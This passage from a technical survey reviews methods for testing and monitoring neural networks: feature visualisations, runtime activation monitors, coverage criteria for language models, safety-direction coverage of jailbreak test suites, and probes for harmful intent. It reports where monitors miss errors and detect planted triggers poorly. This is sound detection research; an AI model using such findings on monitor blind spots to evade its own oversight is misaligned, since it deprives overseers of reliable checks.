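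Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. They advise combining the visualisations with real images, as the method's proponents had already recommended, but warn that even this combination can mislead.

### Finding a weakness and ruling one out

An unreliable method can be good enough for finding weaknesses, because testers can check what it turns up. Suppose a tester suspects from a feature map that a detector relies on legs to recognize people. The tester can collect street images in which parked cars hide people's legs, along with images of fully visible people of similar size in similar light. If the detector misses far more people in the first group, the weakness is real, even if the feature map was weak evidence for it. If it doesn't, the tester has only lost some time.

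Arguing that no weakness exists would require a complete search. Checking each of SqueezeNet's roughly 3,000 maps would not be enough, because combinations of maps matter too, and there are about 4.5 million pairs alone. The search would also have to cover every relevant concept, including those nobody has thought to label. HUDD cannot make the search complete, because it groups only failures a test suite has already exposed.

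*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) measured how often a search misses a weakness known to exist. It compared visualisations of 24 networks deliberately trained to be abnormal with those of 12 normal ones, using five methods that included caricatures (a form of feature visualisation) and integrated gradients (a kind of saliency map). A method detected an abnormal network if that network's visualisations differed more from the normal ones than any normal network's did. All five methods usually succeeded when the abnormality also lowered ordinary test accuracy, but they did much worse with subtle abnormalities.

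| Abnormality | Networks | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger in the image changes the answer | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Class numbers printed on training images | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Blurred faces in training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the five methods detected that a network had been trained without images of backpacks, although it misclassified every backpack. Denain and Steinhardt used only 50 random images, which probably included no backpacks, but this is realistic because a tester who doesn't know about a weakness won't know which images to look at. Even when the methods compared affected images directly with unaffected ones, many did little better than chance.

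Results like these determine how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose a tester thinks a weakness is as likely as not, and uses a method that detects it with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the weakness is there anyway is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

With a detection rate of d = 0.9, the probability falls from 50% to 9%. It falls only to 43% with d = 0.25, Grad-CAM's rate for printed class numbers, and stays at 50% with d = 0, as for missing classes. Denain and Steinhardt recommend planting weaknesses in networks to measure such detection rates, though this works only for the kinds of weakness that somebody has thought to plant.

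## Monitoring internal activations during operation

Tests and feature-map studies before release will leave some weaknesses undiscovered. A runtime monitor is meant to limit the harm these cause. It compares the network's internal activations during operation with a record from training and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. An automated car, for example, can then hand control to the driver or, if there is none, carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk.

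A developer who installs a monitor claims only that the system can tell when the network's activity does not resemble what the training data produced. This is a more modest claim than the one developers want high coverage to support, which is that the network will be right on images nobody has tested. A computer can check the resemblance for every image without knowing the correct answer. But the monitor improves safety only if unusual activity tends to accompany wrong answers, and developers have to establish that by experiment.

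### Patterns, boxes and distances

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are on and which are off:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, write down 1 for every ReLU neuron in a layer near the output that has a positive activation, and 0 for every other neuron in that layer.
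3. Store the resulting patterns separately for each class. Then add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. (The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.)
4. In use, raise an alarm if the pattern for a new image is not in the set for the predicted class.

Suppose the layer has four neurons and the training images of cars produced only the patterns 1100 and 1110. In use, the network classifies a scooter with the pattern 0101 as a car. This pattern differs from 1100 in two positions and from 1110 in three, so the monitor raises an alarm if γ is 0 or 1 and accepts the answer if γ is 2. With γ = 1, the monitor accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns for cars. With γ = 2, it accepts 14, so only two patterns would trigger an alarm.

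An alarm from this monitor guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within γ of the new one. Cheng and colleagues expect this guarantee to make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, the network's answer may still be right, because the guarantee covers only the training data.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses the strength of each neuron's response, which on/off patterns ignore. For each class, its method divides the activations of the correctly classified training images into clusters and records every neuron's lowest and highest value in each cluster. With two neurons, these ranges form a rectangle, or box. In the paper's example, one class has a box from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The other class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 and from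 0.27 to 0.39. A new input with activations of 0.20 and 0.40 is outside both boxes, so the monitor raises an alarm whichever class the network predicts. An on/off monitor would accept it as a member of the first class, because both neurons are on.

Boundary coverage rewards a test suite for leaving ranges of this kind, whereas here leaving them triggers an alarm.

A single unusual training image can greatly enlarge a box. To avoid this, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, replace each neuron's full range within a cluster with an interval that contains about 95% of its values. Their monitor raises an alarm when too few neurons fall inside their intervals. Other monitors compute a distance between the new activations and those from training, which can be the distance to the k-th nearest stored input or the Mahalanobis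 distance that some versions of surprise coverage also use. The developer chooses the distance that triggers the alarm.

A more selective check would look for particular features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final part has been shown to rely on. Those features could be absent even when the input passes every check on its pixels and the network gives a confident answer. This check would apply the findings of feature analysis during operation, provided the analysis had identified the right features.

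### A coverage score for single inputs

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, adapt coverage to monitoring. Their score describes how thoroughly the training data, rather than a test suite, exercised each neuron, and a new input gets a low score if its activations fall where the training data were sparse. They first compute a state for each neuron:

state = sigmoid(α × activation × gradient)

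The gradient is the rate at which a change in the activation would alter the gap between the network's class probabilities and an even spread over all classes. It is there to give more weight to neurons that influence the answer. The sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it does so. The score for a state is

coverage of state = min(density, r) / r

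The density is how common a neuron's state was in the training data, estimated from a histogram. The parameter r is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. With r = 1, three neurons whose states have densities of 2, 0.5 and 0 score 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The monitor adds up these averages over several layers and raises an alarm when the total is below a threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table shows what share of them got past each monitor when its threshold accepted 95% of the familiar images:

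| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron Activation Coverage | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 24.3% | 53.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32.2% | 72.3% |

This is a better result than neuron coverage achieved in most studies of testing, but it is less clear how much of it is due to coverage. In one comparison on ImageNet, 16.6% of unfamiliar images went undetected with the full formula and 35.7% without the gradient, so much of the advantage came from information about the network's output. The settings also matter. On CIFAR-10, using a single layer, raising α from 100 to 1,000 increased the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected from 23.5% to 92.7%.

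Liu and colleagues also use coverage to judge a whole network. They average each neuron's coverage over all its possible states, then average over the neurons. They hypothesise that a network whose neurons covered more of their states during training will generalise better. To test this, they trained networks on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and left one kind out. Every 300 training steps, they measured coverage and accuracy on the unseen kind, then compared how the two measures ranked the versions of the network. The rank correlation, averaged over four datasets, ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four network designs. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.62 when they replaced coverage with the usual measure, accuracy on held-out images of the kinds used in training. Choosing the version with the highest coverage improved accuracy on the unseen kind by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage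 points.

Coverage therefore tracks generalisation here, but only among versions of one network from the same training run. The score also depends on the training data alone, so a network gets the same value whatever new domain it is deployed in. A developer can use the score to help choose which version to release, but not to estimate how accurate that version will be in a particular city. The theorem by Garg and colleagues implies that even unlabelled images from the city would not be enough for that estimate without further assumptions.

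### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor that separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly may still be a poor safety device. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. As an invented example, take 1,000 images, of which 100 are unusually bright. The network gets 5% of the ordinary images and 20% of the bright ones wrong:

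| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 855 | 45 |
| Unusually bright images | 80 | 20 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 100 bright ones, catching 20 of the 65 errors but rejecting 80 correct answers. The 20% error rate for bright images is realistic. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every mistake.

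They then measured the problem in 54 scenarios, pairing each of two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate the perfect detector. When the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, every alarm was justified, because the network had no correct answer available. Even so, in the median scenario the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or adversarial, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

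The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead at catching unfamiliar inputs. The figures for Neuron Activation Coverage measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, not how many of a network's mistakes it would catch.

A monitor meant to catch errors should define normal activity using only the training images that the network classifies correctly. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that made the boxes much larger. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Both Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues had already excluded misclassified training images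 when building their monitors.

### Monitors trained on a detector's mistakes

All of these monitors learn only what normal activity looks like. A developer with labelled images can also train a second network to recognise the activity that accompanies mistakes. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, did this for object detectors:

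1. Train the detector on 60% of the driving images.
2. Run it on another 20%. Label each image "error" if the detector's mean average precision on it is below 0.5, and "no error" otherwise.
3. Take the feature maps from the last layer of the detector's main image-processing part and set the weakest activations, for example the lowest 80%, to zero.
4. Train a second network to predict the label from these maps, and test it on the remaining 20%.

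Yatbaz and colleagues report that, on the BDD driving images, the share of errors their monitor missed was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than with earlier methods.

An average over classes can hide one missed pedestrian, so Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, label an image "error" if the detector misses any vehicle or person. Their monitor uses feature maps from four layers and learns a weight for each. The table compares it with a monitor that uses only the last layer and doesn't remove weak activations, and with one that uses only the detector's confidence in its boxes. The figures are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen image with an error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5.

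| Detector and data | Confidence only | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The feature maps add useful information on KITTI, but almost nothing beyond the detector's own confidence on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting. Setting weak activations to zero did not help. In all four cases, the last-layer monitor missed at least as many errors with this step as without it.

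With its chosen thresholds, the four-layer monitor missed between 3% and 21% of the images with errors. Keser and Knoll do not report how many images without errors it flagged, which matters because a monitor can miss few errors by flagging nearly every image. For the 3% miss rate, their other figures imply that about 31% of the alarms were false.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) report false alarms in *TRIM*, which monitors CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in laser scans, on nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes. TRIM summarises each feature map in five numbers, such as its mean and maximum, and uses four successive scans covering 1.5 seconds. A scan counts as an error if the detector misses a road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car. Using four scans instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing,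 probably because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so at least one that the detector is sure of.

### Errors caught and false alarms

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a box monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The next table compares it with other monitors that have separate results for wrong and right answers. The rates for the on/off patterns and the runway monitor were calculated from the shares of all images in each study.

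| Monitor | Data | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns, γ = 0 (Cheng and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 69% | 6.9% |
| On/off patterns, γ = 2 (Cheng and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 16% | 0.4% |
| Clustered intervals (Hashemi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 22% | 10% |
| Clustered intervals (Hashemi and colleagues) | German traffic signs | 50% | 10% |
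| Mahalanobis distance (Hashemi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 24% | 10% |
| Boxes (Dario and colleagues) | Synthetic runway images | 20% | 8% |
| TRIM, lower threshold (Yatbaz and colleagues) | nuScenes | 80% | 50% |
| TRIM, higher threshold (Yatbaz and colleagues) | nuScenes | 50% | 24% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would flag equal shares of wrong and right answers. The digit monitor with γ = 0 flags wrong answers at ten times the rate of right ones. The ratio is only about two on runways and laser scans, which are much closer to real safety-critical tasks.

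Networks are usually right more often than wrong, so even a moderate false-alarm rate makes most alarms false. In the nuScenes test, 918 of 6,019 scans contained an error. At the lower threshold, TRIM flags about 730 of these and about 2,560 scans without an error. It therefore flags more than half of all scans, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged scans contain an error. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM as one signal among several rather than as a standalone alarm.

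The runway monitor performed worst when the detector made the most errors. On ordinary images, the detector was wrong 20% of the time and the monitor caught a fifth of those errors. Under heavy image noise, the detector was wrong 82% of the time and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that the monitor compares the activations for each box the detector draws, so it has nothing to compare when the detector misses the runway altogether. A monitor of this kind would also fail to flag a pedestrian the detector missed.

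Dario and colleagues also tried a much simpler check of properties such as an image's brightness and how many edges it contains. Under heavy noise, it caught every error because it rejected every image. On ordinary images, they combined both monitors with a check that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended limits. Together, the three caught about half of the errors, but they also wrongly rejected 31% of all images, which the detector had got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with these monitors would be available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

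The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on their consequences. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this rate for a robot monitor that raises an alarm when the robot has gone too long without making progress. In one setting, stopping the robot was worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in at most 1.01% of successful runs. The developers had tuned the monitor to 5%, and the rate on new runs was 7.25%. A car that brakes at every alarm would need a similar calculation that includes the risk of being hit from behind.

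### Testing a monitor on shifts chosen in advance

A monitor's error rates are estimated from a sample, and they can change as much as the detector's when conditions change. With the threshold fixed, Hashemi and colleagues' monitor for traffic signs flagged 97% of the wrong answers caused by altered contrast but only 39% of those caused by blur. A developer who tested only altered contrast would have overestimated how many errors the monitor catches under blur.

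Developers therefore need to decide which shifts to test before seeing any results. For a pedestrian detector, these might include fog, a dirty lens, reflective clothing and a new city. Developers should set the alarm threshold on separate data, then collect labelled images for each shift and report both error rates for each. If they adjust the threshold to improve the results on those same images, the reported error rates will be too low. Guérin and colleagues gave five of their six monitors the threshold that worked best in hindsight, which is reasonable for a comparison but impossible in a moving car because the correct labels are not available.

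The sample also has to contain enough of the detector's mistakes. A monitor must catch all of 299 independent errors to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of errors. Cheng and colleagues' digit network was wrong on 1.19% of images, so collecting 299 errors would take about 25,000 labelled images, and about as many again for each shift with a similar error rate.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can change with operating conditions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot failure monitor that adjusts its threshold during operation. In most simulated tests, it raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs, close to its target. Under compound drift, where failures were much more frequent, the rate was between 19% and 37%.

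To detect input shifts that nobody anticipated, Cheng and colleagues suggest tracking how often alarms occur across a whole fleet. With γ = 2, their monitor flags 0.6% of digits under normal conditions. If that share rose to 5% in use, the developers would know that the inputs had changed, even if they could not trust any single alarm.

The error rates in these studies come from public datasets, synthetic images or simulation, not from monitors in deployed systems. Cheng and colleagues also tried their monitor on a system that identifies the car in front during motorway driving, but they give no figures for it. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* includes some runs on real robots, but too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

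## Coverage and internal features in language models

Most coverage experiments used image networks, and Guo and colleagues' survey lists applying the methods to other tasks and models as an open challenge. Language models are difficult to test this way because they have far more neurons than a typical image network, their inputs vary in length, and many of them write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers.

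### Neurons in a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part updates each token's list using information from other tokens, so "bank" can end up with different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The feed-forward part then processes each token's list separately with two ordinary layers of neurons.

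A tester has to decide which of these numbers count as neurons. Ren and colleagues include four groups from each block: the outputs of the attention heads (parallel units in the attention part), those outputs after another set of weights is applied, and the outputs of both feed-forward layers. They exclude the queries, keys and values, which the attention part uses to work out what each token takes from the others. In the standard designs, this gives about 65,000 neurons for BERT, which Google released in 2018, and about 745,000 for the smallest version of Llama 2. Only one of the four groups passes through a function such as a ReLU. The other three have no natural "off" state, so a threshold for them is even more arbitrary than in an image network.

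Every neuron also produces one activation per token, so a sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 activations per neuron. Ren and colleagues average them, much as testers of image networks average a feature map, so a strong response to a single token can disappear. This is a drawback because a small change to a text can change a model's output. In one of their examples, a model judging whether two questions mean the same thing changes its answer when "medicine" becomes "medicwne".

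The size of these models rules out several criteria. The widest layers of the smallest Llama 2 have 11,008 neurons each, so combinatorial coverage of one such layer has about 240 million conditions for pairs of neurons and 1.8 trillion for triples. NLC needs about 5.5 billion covariances for the whole model, which is still feasible. Ren and colleagues rejected combinatorial and path coverage because their complexity is exponential, and top-k and sign-sign coverage for needing more computation than most alternatives. They also left out criteria that use layer-wise relevance propagation, which they consider unsuitable for models that generate text.

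### Seven criteria on language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on three types of transformer: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage, NLC, an incremental version of NLC, and causal coverage. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text and classify it. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama write one token after another. T5, an encoder-decoder model, reads one text and writes another. They trained the models further for four classification tasks, such as sorting news stories and judging film reviews, and also used translation and summarisation. They tested some criteria at several thresholds, so most of the classification results cover 33 configurations (11 settings on three models).

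The first experiment separates mistakes from mere novelty, as Yuan and colleagues had done for images. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 altered versions that left the answer unchanged ("noise") or 5,000 altered versions that made it wrong ("errors"). The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed:

| Criterion | Encoder-only, noise / errors | Decoder-only, noise / errors | Encoder-decoder, noise / errors |
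|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 19.3 / 19.8 | 21.6 / 22.1 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 19.4 / 20.1 | 21.8 / 22.6 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues report that errors increased coverage more than harmless noise did, by an average of 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% in their results. The rounded figures in their table give 0.23 percentage points. By any of these figures, noise accounts for about 95% of the increase. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons, so it is probably real for some criteria, but it is far too small for a tester to use to determine whether a suite contains errors.

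The 5,000 ordinary texts already had a boundary coverage of 45% to 50%, whereas ordinary test images gave LeNet-5 a score below 1%. Such a high score for ordinary texts suggests that the neurons' recorded ranges were much too narrow. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that testers currently choose the data for setting these ranges by trial and error, and that simply using more data is impractical because language models have so much training data.

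Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a small subset, one as large as the original set and one larger. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller suite of copies lowest. This held in 26 of 33 configurations, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. The larger suite of copies should score higher than the smaller one because of its size alone, so comparing it with the originals is more informative. The originals scored higher than the larger suite in 30 of the 33 configurations. In two of the other three, neuron coverage of BERT was already at or near 100% for every suite.

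This result is more favourable than the one Yuan and colleagues obtained for images, where multisection coverage gave higher scores to the noisy copies. Averaging over tokens may explain part of the difference, because a copy with one altered word has nearly the same average activations as the original.

Coverage also tended to be higher when the texts were balanced between classes. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59% to 67.5% and then to 83%. Among other uses, Ren and colleagues suggest that coverage could help to choose a varied set of unlabelled texts for people to label.

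Finally, they used coverage to guide the generation of tests. A program altered 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, until it had produced 10,000 new ones:

| Guidance | Texts that caused a wrong answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random alterations) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
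| All three together | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures, which is well within chance. Combining the three scores raised the yield by 4.56 percentage points, a relative increase of 29%. But the guided search put texts that raised coverage back in the queue and altered them again, whereas the random search, as Ren and colleagues describe it, altered only the original texts. Changes could therefore accumulate in the guided search. The same weakness may affect TensorFuzz's comparison with random search. The combined search kept a text if any of the three scores rose, so it probably kept the most texts, and that alone could explain why it did best. Repeated changes can also alter a text's meaning, and a different answer may then be correct.

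The models in this study date from 2018 to 2023 and have between 12 million and 7 billion parameters (the values learned in training). Ren and colleagues found similar success rates for BERT, T5 and Llama and conclude that size made no difference within this range. But the three models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Many current models are also far larger, and none of the six tasks involves a long conversation or a series of actions.

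### Coverage of safety-related directions

Language models respond to grammar, topic, tone and much else unrelated to safety, so a count of active neurons mostly reflects these. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for "representation-aware coverage criteria", therefore measures coverage only along directions in the model's internal activity that are related to harmful requests. The criteria are meant for judging sets of prompts that test whether a model refuses to produce harmful content. A large set may consist mostly of rephrased versions of a few requests.

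The method has three steps:

1. Run about 100 harmful requests, balanced across categories such as harassment, violence and deception, through the model and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one block to the next. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions in which these hidden states vary most.
2. For each test prompt, measure how far its hidden state extends along each direction.
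3. Compute six coverage scores from these 64 numbers.

Three of the scores are versions of neuron coverage, top-k coverage and multisection coverage that use directions instead of neurons. A fourth counts pairs of directions that are active together. For the last two, Wei and colleagues sort the 100 requests into 32 clusters. One score counts the clusters that the tests reach, and the other counts the clusters that have a test far from their centre.

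Wei and colleagues want a score that hardly changes when a tester adds rephrased or harmless prompts, but rises when the tester adds prompts that succeed in getting harmful content from the model. They tried this on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using two public collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average percentage increase in coverage for RACC's six scores and for five older criteria based on neurons:

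| Prompts added to the suite | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rephrased copies | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Requests that produced harmful content | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Harmless requests raised coverage under the neuron criteria more than anything else did. This is reasonable for a criterion that measures novelty in general, since harmless requests differ from the rest of the suite, but it makes the criterion unsuitable for this purpose. The difference also affects prompt selection. Wei and colleagues built a pool of candidate prompts, half of them rephrased or harmless, and selected half of the pool by coverage gain. With RACC, 70% of the selected SorryBench prompts were useful, compared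 with only 25% with the neuron criteria and about 50% expected from random selection.

The evidence that RACC responds specifically to successful prompts is weaker. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on one model, Vicuna, to check how the settings affect the scores. They write that successful prompts consistently added more coverage than ordinary harmful requests, but their tables show the opposite for most criteria. At the default settings, successful prompts added less coverage in 10 of 12 comparisons.

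Harmless prompts can still raise the coverage score. The prompt that added most to the score for pairs was a question about how to protect user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once and so covered 276 pairs. Wei and colleagues regard the directions as meaningful safety concepts because the prompts that extend furthest along a given direction share a theme. The two examples they print for the "violence" direction are questions about how to make a crossbow at home and how to make a spear at home. These prompts also share almost all their wording, so the direction might partly reflect the phrasing.

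RACC depends heavily on the requests that define its directions. When Wei and colleagues defined them using requests from only two categories of harm, coverage was 10% lower for tests that shared one of the two categories than for tests that shared both, and 25% lower for tests that shared neither. They take this as confirmation that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that a category missing from the requests adds little to the score, so a suite can reach high coverage without testing it. Neuron coverage has the same limitation for anything missing from the training data.

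Wei and colleagues compare RACC only with neuron criteria, not with the simpler method of removing harmless prompts with a text classifier and near-duplicates with a text-similarity measure. That method needs no access to the tested model, whereas RACC needs the model's hidden states, which developers of closed models don't usually share. They list the use of artificial test suites as a limitation, and the largest model they tried has 13 billion parameters.

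### Features from sparse autoencoders

A direction found by principal component analysis may mix several concepts. Many researchers have hoped that sparse autoencoders would separate the concepts more cleanly. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. If h is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes

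z = f(W₁h + b₁) and then ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z has many more entries than h, and the function f sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that ĥ is close to h while few entries of z are active. Each entry of z is a learned feature. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 has about 131,000 features, about 114 of which are active for a typical token. Researchers find out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature in this autoencoder responds to mentions of living rooms.

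If the features found by sparse autoencoders matched the concepts a model uses, they would be natural units for a coverage criterion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well autoencoders recover features, using artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly complete list of features. If the same holds in real models, a test suite could activate every feature in the list and still leave most of the model's own features untested.

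Features could still help detect particular things, such as a harmful request. The usual tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that use a small number of autoencoder features, typically 16 or 128. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

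Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one that works best on validation data. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would improve the developer's results on new data. With plenty of training data, the developer would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding the probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In a direct comparison, autoencoder probes did no better than ordinary probes when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

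Kantamneni and colleagues then tested both kinds of probe on eight tasks with shifted inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that early results in the project repeatedly favoured autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared once they compared them with a strong enough alternative.

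Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result on a task directly related to safety. Linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. They describe linear probes as very effective and needing little compute. Partly because of this result, they decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

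Sam Marks, who has used autoencoder features to remove bias from a classifier, objected that such experiments are not a fair test of autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise any better than an ordinary one. He would consider the test fair if people chose the probe's features based on their understanding of them. Members of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. They had also considered other failed applications and known defects, such as missing features.

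Kantamneni and colleagues tested a method close to Marks's proposal, with language models in place of people. One model described the eight features in a probe, and another ranked them by relevance. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment. Using this ranking to keep only the most relevant feature produced small gains in AUROC on shifted data, of 0.024 for this probe and 0.052 in a second task.

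Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody had thought of. They use this distinction to reconcile the good and bad results. If they are right, testers could use autoencoders as they use feature maps in image networks, to suggest weaknesses to check with new inputs.

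### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

The strongest positive evidence comes from a method that starts with a particular task instead of a general list of features. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, look for the steps by which a model solves the task, then check whether it takes the same steps on a new input. Take the sentence "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Their main method works as follows:

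1. Write down how to solve the task. Here, the key variable is whether the right name came first or second.
2. Find where the model stores this variable. To do this, run the model on two sentences, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as it should. A search finds the part for which this works most often.
3. For a new sentence, copy the same part of its activations into runs on several sentences that the model is known to complete correctly. The score is the share of these runs that give the expected name.

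If the model answers "Anna" to the new sentence, the stored value should be "first", and copying that value into a sentence about Ben and Lucy should make the model answer "Ben". If the model often gives a different answer, it probably did not reach "Anna" in the usual way, and the method predicts that "Anna" is a mistake. The method does not need the right answer to the new sentence to make this prediction.

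Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They changed the inputs of five tasks, each in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives AUROC values for telling right answers from wrong ones in five of the ten cases. The confidence column shows the best of four variants, and the ordinary probe uses activations at the last token of the prompt.

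| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with a name, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

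The method gave the best predictions in eight of the ten cases. Its advantage appears mainly when the inputs change. On price questions in the familiar currency, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and the score based on the mechanism 0.91. With a different currency, the probe dropped to 0.63, while the score based on the mechanism fell only to 0.86. A developer who had compared the two on familiar data would have chosen the probe, which failed when the currency changed.

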